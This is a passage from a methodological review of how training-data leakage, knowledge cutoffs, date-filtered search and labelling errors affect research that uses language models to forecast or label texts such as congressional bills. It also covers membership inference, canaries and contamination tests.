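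There is also less text to train on for earlier periods. Luo and colleagues trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. It scores 43.3% on ARC-Easy, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. The modern wording of the questions probably accounts for part of that difference.

Old documents don't guarantee clean training either. Luo and colleagues report that another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, can correctly name the US president in 1936. For their own model, they had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that archives had added to scanned books. Modern example answers in instruction tuning would also have brought in modern vocabulary and views, so they built the answers only from words in a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

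The effect of a date limit on the results depends on how a researcher uses the model. Yan and colleagues asked models to rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's stock. When they had each year's headlines rated by the model whose training data ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the model with data through 2024 rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. All the models had the same size and training budget, so the later model's knowledge of the period probably explains the increase.

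Kelly and colleagues instead built stock portfolios from their models' numerical representations, and found no such advantage for the version that had read later text. Lookahead bias, the use of information from after the forecast date, depends on both the model and the application, according to He and colleagues. A regression fitted on a model's representations can make up for weaker comprehension of language. Prompting a model directly for forecasts involves no such regression, so these portfolio results are weak evidence that leakage would be harmless in a study of bills.

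Each yearly version is also a separate text generator, so an average over forecasts from 2014 to 2024 covers eleven functions, any one of which may do better or worse than the average.

### Can a researcher trust a stated cutoff?

For most models, nobody outside the company knows the dates of the training texts. The developer may state a knowledge cutoff, a claim that the training data contain nothing after a given date, and many researchers test on events after that date. Paleka and colleagues call such cutoffs more a guideline than a guarantee. Developers publish them to tell users when answers become unreliable, and a cutoff may refer only to pretraining, with newer texts used for later tuning.

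Testing a model's knowledge can give an earlier cutoff than the stated one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US facts, such as monthly inflation and month-end stock prices. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021. *LLMLagBench* (2025) similarly found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although its stated cutoff was July 2024.

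Starting a study at the earlier date would be risky. A model that can't recall the inflation rate for a given month may still have read about a famous bill from that month, and even partial recall makes forecasts look much better. Some researchers add a date instruction to the prompt, but this doesn't solve the problem. It left GPT-5's accuracy almost unchanged in tests by Qian and colleagues.

A stated cutoff that is too early is more dangerous. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denies knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The researchers can't rule out a good guess, because the press had already discussed a possible visit in October. They recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or, for a strict limit,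 using the model's release date. Even then, a hidden system prompt can add later facts. The one for Anthropic's chat product reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, but a model can fail this check without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier half of their questions. The likely reason is that training data is more informative about events soon after the cutoff than about later ones. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because leakage can offset weaker forecasting skill in the earlier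 period. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone can't distinguish leakage from differences in skill. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as an exact cutoff or a comparable model whose training data can't have included the outcomes.

Small point-in-time models have a different limitation, which is that they may contain too little information about events before their cutoffs to forecast well. The ones that Qian and colleagues tested scored near chance on dated facts from both before and after their cutoffs. The scores on later facts are reassuring about leakage.

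### Search can bring the future back

A model can find an outcome online even if its training data doesn't reveal it. Then $\lambda_r$ may be 1 for every text, because the information comes from the web, $w$, rather than the training data, $t$. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports substantial leakage from both models' memories and unfiltered retrieval, and finds that a backtest must control both together.

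Most researchers try to control search with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They searched for pages from before each question opened and retrieved about a hundred per question. A language model then judged whether each page contained later information. Its scores agreed with human annotators' scores on 76% of the documents the annotators checked.

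For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, with 81% and 55%. The leaks came about in four ways:

- A website owner had updated an old page. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.
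- An old article had new material beside it. A 2016 article on missiles came with a link to a story about a launch in December 2023.
- A page showed a wrong date. One that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page left something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

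El Lahib and colleagues also measured how this affects forecasts. They gave a model different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's cutoff. The average squared error was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. With only the pages that gave strong evidence or revealed the answer, the error fell to 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect would be smaller across a set that included questions without such pages.

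Removing pages that mention later events is only a partial remedy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an earlier version of a removed page may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read that version, so removing the page can make the test too easy. The ranking of search results can also reveal information from after the cutoff date. When they searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally known only during the pandemic.

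A saved copy of the web from the right date excludes later edits, but the program that searches it may still have learned from later text. Many search programs use an encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that the program can find passages similar to a query. Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, trained encoders with yearly cutoffs on the calls in which companies discuss their results with analysts. In a series where each encoder continued the training of the previous one, later encoders found the right passages in older calls more often than the encoder available at the time. Extra training on old calls didn't produce this gain, so it came from the later text. However, the later encoders didn't improve forecasts of stock returns.

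Search can also spoil an ordinary benchmark when a model looks up the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes links that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that reveal the context of a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. For a study of past bills, putting dated documents in the prompt is safer than allowing live search, as long as the researcher selects them without using knowledge of what happened later.

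### Generating hypotheses

Some researchers use language models to suggest hypotheses rather than to make forecasts. Ludwig and colleagues treat this as a prediction problem. The text piece $r$ is now a prompt that describes a research setting or contains a set of documents, and the model's response is a hypothesis. The loss measures the hypothesis's quality, which researchers often judge informally. The average loss over many settings shows how useful the model would be in other settings, provided there is no training leakage.

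Suppose an economist wants to know how much schooling raises earnings. Ability affects both, so the economist needs an instrument, a variable that changes how much schooling people get but affects their earnings in no other way. One well-known proposed instrument is the distance from a person's home to the nearest college. A model that suggests this distance may only be repeating the literature. A model that repeats the literature would score well on a test of famous studies even if it couldn't suggest a useful instrument for a new question.

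Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, faced the same problem when they tested a data-analysis program on a job-training study with a famous result. They renamed the columns, resampled the data and shifted the outcomes so that the published estimate would no longer be correct. Disguising a research setting is harder when testing a model's hypotheses, because the model needs the details to suggest anything sensible. Unpublished settings are a better choice for such tests because, like confidential texts, they should not be in the training data.

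Leakage matters less if the economist only wants one good idea. A hypothesis that the model copied from an old paper can still be true, and the economist can test it on new data. But its success would be little evidence of the quality of the model's next suggestion.

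## Can queries reveal whether a text was in the training data?

Some studies can't rule out leakage by design, for example because the researcher has only past bills and a commercial model with undisclosed training data. The researcher can then query the model for signs that the bills were in its training data. Such queries can provide strong evidence that a text was included, but evidence that it was absent is much harder to get.

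### Completing a text from its first half

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig and colleagues sampled 10,000 bills, gave GPT-4o each bill's number and the first half of its description, and asked for the rest. For 344 bills, the response matched the original word for word. In a similar test on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, 60 responses matched.

An exact match is strong evidence of exposure, but a failure is hardly evidence at all. Suppose a model can complete 5% of the descriptions it saw in training and one in 10,000 of those it didn't see, and that the researcher initially puts the chance of exposure at 50%. After an exact completion, Bayes' rule raises that chance to

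$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.0001}\approx 99.8\%.$$

After a failure, the probability that a text was in the training data falls only from 50% to $0.95/(0.95+0.9999)$, or about 48.7%. The 9,656 failures therefore don't suggest that GPT-4o had never seen those bills. Ludwig and colleagues also note that a model can benefit from a text without memorising it.

A match is stronger evidence that a text was in the training data when the missing half is hard to guess. Many bill descriptions end in the stock phrase "and for other purposes", so matching those words proves nothing. But one of the completed headlines ends with an analyst's new price target of 62 for a video-game company, which a model is unlikely to guess. A researcher can estimate the rate of lucky guesses by running the same test on bills introduced after the model's release.

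Ludwig and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the completed descriptions were to the originals. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average was 0.83, compared with 0.38 for random pairs of bills. This is weaker evidence than the exact matches, because any sensible continuation of a bill's first half will resemble the original more than a random bill does.

GPT-4o's forecasts of whether the bills passed provide much less evidence than the completions, since they were slightly less accurate than always answering "no". But an appendix table in *Large Language Models* shows that GPT-4o predicted passage for 19.8% of the bills that passed the House and 3.1% of those that didn't. About a third of the bills it expected to pass did, compared with 7.4% of all the bills. GPT-4o may have inferred this from the wording, since some kinds of bill are uncontroversial, or it may have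 remembered the outcomes. The forecasting prompt also included each bill's number, so GPT-4o didn't have to rely on the description alone. The completions show that it had seen some of the descriptions, but they don't show whether it had seen the results of the votes.

### Instructions to ignore later information

A date instruction in the prompt made little difference to the completions. When Ludwig and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only information available up to the date each bill was introduced, it still completed 330 descriptions exactly. With a similar instruction for headlines, the number of exact matches rose from 60 to 73. The researchers call this increase surprising, but a difference of 13 in 10,000 may be noise, since GPT-4o's responses can vary between calls.

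These tests show that the memorised text is still accessible, but they don't directly test the instruction. A bill's description already exists when the bill is introduced, so a response that repeats it contains no later information. A better test is to look for content that could only have come from later text. Ludwig and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sarkar and Vafa, who asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. More than 25% of the responses mentioned Covid-19, a name that didn't exist until 2020.

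Another approach is to remove names and dates from the text so that the model can't recognise the case. This may work for a headline about a company, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what to remove from a bill's description.

### Membership inference

Most texts don't produce an exact completion, so researchers have looked for subtler signs that a model was trained on them. Membership inference means trying to determine from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this with black-box access to classification models from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on records it was trained on from its predictions on other records.

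*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simpler method that uses the model's loss on the text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss of a language model is

$$L(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i};t).$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. The researcher picks a loss threshold and classifies every text below it as part of the training data.

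A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, like a formulaic bill description. Later scores try to correct for this. One divides the loss by a measure of how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, and another by the loss of a second language model. Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words.

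These scores can suggest exposure but rarely prove it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why in the context of copyright lawsuits. To convince a judge, the owner of a text $r$ has to show that the test has a low false positive rate:

$$\Pr\big(\text{test says } r \text{ is a member}\;\big|\;\text{the model's training data exclude } r\big).$$

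This is a probability over training runs. To estimate it, someone would have to train the model many times on the same data without $r$. An outsider doesn't know what the data are, and even one training run of a large model is very expensive.

A common substitute is to apply the test to texts written after the model's cutoff, which can't be in the training data, and count how many it wrongly identifies as training data. But newer texts also differ from older ones in their subjects, names and dates, so a low false positive rate on bills from 2026 doesn't show that the rate is low on bills from 1996. Some researchers instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object that people quote and discuss the published version in other texts that end up in the training data. The model may then predict the published version better than the drafts even if it wasn't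 trained on the published text itself.

That objection is stronger in court than in a forecasting study. A copyright owner has to prove that the developer used the original, but a researcher who worries about leakage also cares about quotations and news reports. The researcher still needs to know the test's false alarm rate, which the comparison with newer texts doesn't provide.

### Membership scores as a filter

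Later evidence mostly supports the sceptics. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Das, Zhang and Tramèr of nine published datasets for testing membership inference. Methods that never queried the model, and only looked for differences between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, outperformed the best membership tests. The paper also cites Maini and others, who are more optimistic about testing a whole dataset than a single passage.

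Roy and colleagues wanted to use membership scores to remove contaminated stock forecasts. They reported a large improvement in investment returns in the March 2026 version of their paper, but withdrew that result in the current version, partly because they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to the new one.

The study used seven open-weight models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and training cutoffs from 2019 to 2024. The prompts were sentences such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at", and a prompt counted as a member if its date fell before the model's cutoff. The study then compared all seven models on the same prompt and tested whether the scores could identify which ones had that date in their training period.

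Roy and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The raw scores gave AUCs as high as 0.99, but mainly because they distinguished the models. The newer Qwen models assign a lower loss to almost any text than the older GPT-2 models, so a low loss identifies a Qwen model, which has a later cutoff. When the researchers adjusted the scores for each model's usual level and spread, the average AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

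One small model, TinyLlama, was an apparent exception, with an AUC of 0.93 when its own scores were compared across dates, but this probably came from gradual changes over time rather than memorisation. If memorisation were the cause, the score should also separate dates just before the cutoff from dates just after it. Within three months of the cutoff, the AUC was 0.38, worse than guessing.

The filter didn't reliably help investors either. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.22 without a filter and 0.37 with the corrected version of the best filter. The difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Simply leaving out the worst model gave a ratio of 0.38.

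These results don't rule out better detection in larger models, which tend to memorise more. Roy and colleagues also wrote the prompts themselves, as templates, so few of the exact sentences are likely to have been in the training data. The study therefore shows that membership scores are a poor guide to whether a model knows about a date, which a forecaster needs to know, but it tests less directly whether the scores can detect a particular document.

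### Proof from a random choice

The false positive rate is easy to calculate if someone makes a random choice before publishing the text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news website that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The owner can later rank all the possible numbers by the model's loss on them, from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the article, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. With $N$ possible numbers, the probability that it ranks in the top $k$ is at most $k/N$, which is one in a million for the top 1,000 out of a billion.

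Such a planted string is called a canary. A researcher who publishes a new dataset can include one, but it is too late to add canaries to bills from the 1990s. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in published text, and long passages recovered from the model as evidence. Long passages work without any preparation because a model would almost never produce them by chance.

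*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions in a benchmark in much the same way. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. A model trained on the file may do so because it has memorised the order of the questions.

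In its simplest form, the test calculates the log probability of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. If $b$ of the shuffled versions have a higher probability than the published one, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also give a faster version:

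1. Divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions, for example 50 blocks of 20.
2. Calculate the log probability of each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each block about 50 times and average the log probabilities.
4. Subtract the average from the result for the published order, and test whether the mean difference over all blocks is above zero.

The method was checked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. The training data included ten benchmark test sets of about 1,000 questions or fewer, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method clearly detected every set inserted at least ten times and sometimes detected sets inserted only twice.

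Repetition also affects how much a benchmark score rises. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the Hubble experiment, whose developers trained two models that differed only in whether their training data included benchmark documents. A single copy raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. If other models behave similarly, the contamination that the ordering test detects most easily is also the kind that distorts scores most.

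Oren and colleagues found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across languages, applied the test to small open-weight models and found signs of contamination at a significance level of 0.001. The test flagged several multilingual benchmarks, including the question-answering set XQUAD, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

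The test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. A file that lists bills by date of introduction often puts related bills next to each other, and a model that has never seen the file might still assign that order a higher probability. Dataset creators can avoid this problem by shuffling a new dataset once before publication. A negative result doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the data, because a developer might have shuffled the entries before training or collected them from separate web pages.

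### Asking about the outcome with only a name and date

In forecasting, the researcher wants to know whether the model remembers the outcome, which it could have learned from many different texts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test this directly. In the June 2026 revision of the paper, they give the model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They define lookahead propensity as

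$$\mathrm{LAP}=P(\text{up})+P(\text{down}).$$

A value near 1 means the model nearly always names a direction, and a value near 0 means it nearly always answers "unknown". For example, given only Kodak's name and the date 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak's shares soared that day after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients.

Gao and colleagues calculated LAP for the company and date of each of about 91,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2023. LAP was at least 0.95 for roughly 23% of them and close to zero for about 42%. For 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023, it was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

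They then tested whether this memory affects the model's forecasts. The model rates each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price, which gives a signal $s$ of 1, 0 or −1. If memory of the outcome influences the rating, the signal should predict returns better where LAP is high. The regression, leaving out the adjustments for each company and date, is

$$\text{next-day return}=a\,s+b\,\mathrm{LAP}+c\,(s\times\mathrm{LAP})+\text{error}.$$

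A positive $c$ indicates leakage. The estimates were $a=0.141$ and $c=0.162$ percentage points, so a one-step improvement in the rating was associated with a 0.14-point higher return where LAP was 0 and a 0.30-point higher return where it was 1. The estimate of $c$ was more than three standard errors from zero. In a second application, which predicts companies' investment from earnings calls, the corresponding estimate was also positive but only about two standard errors from zero.

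The result is consistent with leakage, but other explanations are possible. Average LAP was highest in 2020, when the pandemic caused unusually large price movements. Headlines may have affected prices more at such times, which would also make $c$ positive. Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024, but LAP hardly varied that year, so the regression had little chance of detecting one. The signal's own coefficient was larger in 2024 than in the earlier period, 0.44 compared with 0.21. Different market conditions could explain the increase, but the 2024 coefficient shows that the ratings are useful even without memory of the outcomes.

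A model may also name a direction without remembering anything. LAP was well above zero throughout the period up to 2023, but the same model's accuracy on dated facts fell to chance after mid-2021 in tests by Qian and colleagues. These findings can both be right because the tests used different facts. Still, a high LAP is best treated as only a sign of possible recall. A low LAP doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either, since developers can train a model to answer "unknown" about events after its stated cutoff.

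The same query is harder to interpret for bills. If a researcher asks only whether a numbered bill passed the House, a model that always answers "no" will usually be right. Asking for the date of the vote would be more informative, because a model is unlikely to get the date right by chance.

### A jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie estimate leakage from a model's forecasts. Memory of outcomes should stop at the training cutoff, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff would be a sign of leakage. Simply comparing error before and after the cutoff is misleading because legitimate knowledge also affects the difference.

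Let $g$ be the number of days from the cutoff to the date when an outcome became known, and $m(g)$ the average loss on such questions. The size of the jump is

$$J=\lim_{g\downarrow0}m(g)-\lim_{g\uparrow0}m(g).$$

If the average squared error approaches 0.16 just before the cutoff and 0.21 just after it, $J$ is 0.05. In practice, researchers compare questions from a few months on each side of the cutoff, and often subtract other models' scores on the same questions to adjust for differences in difficulty.

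Zhang and Stadie first tried this on the two copies of a model from their experiment with planted leaks. The jump was 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. However, leakage had improved the contaminated copy's forecasts on the affected questions by only 0.024 on average. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so this copy also became more inclined to answer "no" to other questions, which made its later forecasts worse and the jump larger. The jump can therefore reveal leakage, but it doesn't measure how much the leakage improved the forecasts.

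The method also found jumps in older commercial models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated programming problems. GPT-4o's performance relative to models with later cutoffs was about 9 percentage points higher on problems dated before its October 2023 cutoff than on problems dated after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested.

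The results for newer models' forecasts are less clear and depend on which models serve as the reference. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models that had later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' own cutoffs. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 0.034. When they instead compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known, they found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), but one side of that comparison had only 60 questions.

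Even if the test finds no jump, there could still be a good deal of leakage. In the comparison of the four models, the smallest effects the test could reliably detect were about 0.05 to 0.11. Planting one document per question improved forecasts by about 0.01, far too little for the test to detect.

Most unsuccessful bills fail together when a Congress ends. If a model's training cutoff is near that date, bills resolved just before the cutoff would differ greatly from those resolved just after it, so the model's error could jump at the cutoff even without leakage.

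### Which tests need log probabilities?

Membership scores and the ordering test use the probability of a text that the researcher supplies, while the recall query uses the probability of the model's own one-word answer. Some interfaces return log probabilities only for text the model generates, which is enough for the recall query but not for the other two tests.

| Test | What the researcher needs | Log probabilities? |
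|---|---|---|
| Exact completion | The model's response | No |
| Mention of later events | The model's response | No |
| Membership scores | Probabilities of the tokens in a supplied text | Yes |
| Canary ranking | Probabilities of the real string and its alternatives | Yes |
| Ordering test | Probabilities of a dataset in many orders | Yes |
| Recall query | Probabilities of a few possible answers | Yes, or many repeated calls |
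| Jump at the cutoff | Dated forecasts, outcomes and the cutoff date | No |

For the recall query, repeated calls can replace log probabilities, but this is impractical for a whole dataset. With 100 calls per bill, the standard error of LAP is at most five percentage points, and a study of 10,000 bills would need a million calls. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, so a researcher who uses it can run the recall query only through repeated calls and can't run the membership or ordering tests.

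## When can a model's labels replace human measurement?

Leakage is easier to handle when a researcher uses a model to label texts than when they use it to forecast outcomes. If the researcher labels a whole collection of bills, or a random sample of it, overlap with the training data doesn't bias the result. The main problem is wrong labels, because even a small number of them can change a study's conclusion.

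Cost gives researchers a strong reason to accept that risk. *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) estimates that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes would cost about $1,100 with GPT-5 and about $700,000 with human raters paid $15 an hour.

### The plug-in estimate

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan consider a researcher who wants a quantity $\theta$ that relates the reference measurement $V_r$ to covariates $W_r$. A moment condition is an equation that defines such a quantity by setting an average to zero. For a linear regression of $V$ on $W$, it is

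$$\frac1N\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}D_r\,W_r\,(V_r-W_r'\theta)=0.$$

The difference in brackets is the residual, and the equation requires the residuals to have no linear relation to the covariates. If $W_r$ consists of a constant and an indicator for a Democratic sponsor, the solution gives the share of Republican bills that are about health and the gap between the two parties' shares. The plug-in estimate solves the same equation with the model's labels $\hat V_r=m(r;t)$ in place of $V_r$.

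Suppose each party sponsors 5,000 bills, and 12% of the Democratic bills and 8% of the Republican bills concern health. A model labels all 1,000 of these bills "health", but it also gives that label to 150 other Democratic bills. It labels 98.5% of the bills correctly. However, it labels 15% of the Democratic bills and 8% of the Republican bills "health", so the plug-in estimate of the gap between the parties is seven percentage points instead of four.

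To see where the extra three points come from, write the model's error as $\Delta_r=\hat V_r-V_r$ and solve the moment condition with the model's labels. With all sums over the sample, this gives

$$\beta=\Big(\sum W_rW_r'\Big)^{-1}\sum W_r\hat V_r=\beta^*+\Big(\sum W_rW_r'\Big)^{-1}\sum W_r\Delta_r=\beta^*+\lambda_{\Delta|W}.$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the coefficient the researcher would get from the reference measurement, and $\lambda_{\Delta|W}$ is the coefficient from a regression of the errors on the covariates. This is the first part of Proposition 3 in the paper. In the example, $\lambda_{\Delta|W}$ is the average error on Democratic bills minus the average error on Republican bills, or three points minus zero. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they are related to party:

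| Model's mistakes | Democratic bills labelled "health" | Republican bills labelled "health" | Correct labels | Estimated gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 8% | 100% | 4 |
| Wrongly adds 3% of Democratic bills | 15% | 8% | 98.5% | 7 |
| Misses a quarter of Democratic health bills | 9% | 8% | 98.5% | 1 |
| Finds 90% of health bills and wrongly adds 5% of the rest, in both parties | 15.2% | 11.8% | 94.5% | 3.4 |

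The last model makes the most mistakes but comes closest to the true gap. When the error rates are the same for both parties, the estimated gap is the true gap multiplied by a constant, here $0.90-0.05=0.85$, so it shrinks but keeps its sign.

### Labels as a regressor

A study of whether health bills pass more often than others uses the label on the other side of the regression. Let $Y_r$ be 1 if the bill passed, and write $Y_r=c+\alpha^*V_r+\nu_r$, where $\nu_r$ is the part of the outcome that the topic doesn't account for. A regression of $Y_r$ on the model's label then gives

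$$\alpha=\lambda_{V|\hat V}\,\alpha^*+\lambda_{\nu|\hat V}.$$

$\lambda_{V|\hat V}$ is the coefficient from regressing the reference measurement on the model's label. For yes-or-no labels, it is the share of bills labelled "health" that really are health bills, minus the share of all other bills that really are health bills. $\lambda_{\nu|\hat V}$ is the coefficient from regressing $\nu_r$ on the label.

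Suppose 10% of bills concern health, and 12% of those pass, compared with 6% of other bills, so the true difference is six percentage points. The model labels all the health bills correctly but also mislabels as "health" other bills that make up 5% of the collection. A third of the bills it labels "health" are then about something else, so $\lambda_{V|\hat V}$ is two thirds. If the mislabeled bills pass at the usual 6%, the estimated difference is four percentage points.

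But if the added bills mostly name hospitals after local figures, and 18% of them pass because nobody objects, the estimated difference is 8.7 points. So it isn't safe to assume that labelling errors only make a relation look weaker than it is.

### How much does high accuracy guarantee?

A known accuracy limits the bias. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the smaller of two groups makes up a share $p$ of the texts. The error in the estimated gap is largest when all the mistakes fall in the smaller group and go in the same direction, so it can't exceed $e/p$. With equal groups and 98.5% accuracy, the limit is three percentage points, which is the bias of the model in the example.

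Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. At that accuracy, errors can shift the measured gap between two equal-sized groups by up to ten percentage points. That would not erase a 30-point gap, but it could erase party differences in bill topics, which are often only a point or two. If one group supplies only a tenth of the texts, the possible shift rises to 50 points. These limits hold only if the model is 95% accurate on the study's own texts, not just on a benchmark.

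Lemma 3 of Ludwig and colleagues uses the largest error on any text in the study, $\delta$, instead of the share of wrong labels. Let $g$ be the expression that the moment condition averages, and let $\bar G$ be a limit on how fast $g$ changes with the label. If every label is within $\delta$ of the reference measurement, the average of $g$ changes by at most $\bar G\delta$. The paper states this bound for a sum over the sample, but the proof supports it only for the average. For example, if a model rates the tone of speeches from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than three points, the average tone is off by at most three points.

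The lemma also shows that some text generator with the same $\delta$ causes a bias, as long as $g$ depends on the labels of some texts in the study. One example is a model that rates every speech three points too high. For yes-or-no labels the limit is almost useless, because every mistake has size 1, so a single mistake makes $\delta$ as large as it can be.

Ludwig and colleagues call a model a general-purpose technology for estimation if its labels produce the correct moment condition for every quantity and every collection of texts a researcher might study. Proposition 2, which follows from the lemma, states that a model meets this standard if and only if it reproduces the reference measurement exactly on every text. If it mislabels even one bill, a researcher could study a small set of bills in which that mistake matters.

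This is far too demanding a standard for one study. A second team of trained annotators wouldn't meet it either. The study of the party gap only needs $\lambda_{\Delta|W}$ to be small compared with the gap and its standard error, and the paper's own simulations suggest that this is often the case. For many combinations of topic, covariate, model and prompt, Ludwig and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 5,000 bills and calculated the plug-in estimate with a 95% confidence interval. They then counted how often the interval included the coefficient from the experts' labels for all 10,000 bills:

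| Model | Median regression | Regression at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% |

For half of the regressions with GPT-4o labels, the intervals were almost as reliable as they should be. For the worst 5%, they missed the correct value more than a third of the time. A researcher can't tell from the labels alone which kind of regression they have, but they could find out by hand-labelling a random sample of bills, and could use the same sample to subtract the bias.

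When model labels bias an estimate, a larger sample makes its confidence interval less likely to include the true value. If the bias equals one standard error in a sample of 5,000 bills, a 95% interval includes the true value about 83% of the time. With 500,000 bills, the standard error is a tenth as large but the bias is the same, so the interval almost never includes the true value. Model labels are cheap, which encourages researchers to build datasets this large.

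Researchers can sometimes show that a model's labels can replace human labels in a particular study. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), three GPT models rated metaphors using the same instructions as human participants. The models' familiarity ratings predicted people's response times and the strength of their brain signals about as well as human ratings did, although ratings obtained through ChatGPT's web page did not. Smaller models' ratings showed no relation to human ratings on two Italian datasets. Comparing how well model and human ratings predict people's responses is the right kind of test, because it checks the results of the later analysis and not just the labels. But the researchers could run this test only because they already had the human ratings.

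Other researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. Ludwig and colleagues treat this as an estimation problem too, in which each piece of text is a questionnaire or experimental design and $V_r$ is the average human answer. They cite studies in which models produced more falsely significant findings than people did in psychology experiments, and failed to match people's answers to opinion polls. Leakage is a problem here too, because a model's training data may include the results of published experiments.

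### Changing the model or the prompt

A researcher without reference labels can at least check whether the result depends on the choice of model and prompt. Ludwig and colleagues did this for financial headlines from 2019. They had five models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, label each headline as positive, negative or neutral news for the company. They ran each model with nine prompts that differed in reply format, persona (such as "expert in finance") and instructions (such as to think step by step).

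The researchers then regressed share returns on the labels from each of the 45 combinations. For ten-day returns, the median coefficient on a positive label was 0.64 percentage points, but the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from −1.58 to 1.19. For one-day returns, they ranged from −2.48 to 0.08. Whether an estimate was statistically significant also depended on the combination.

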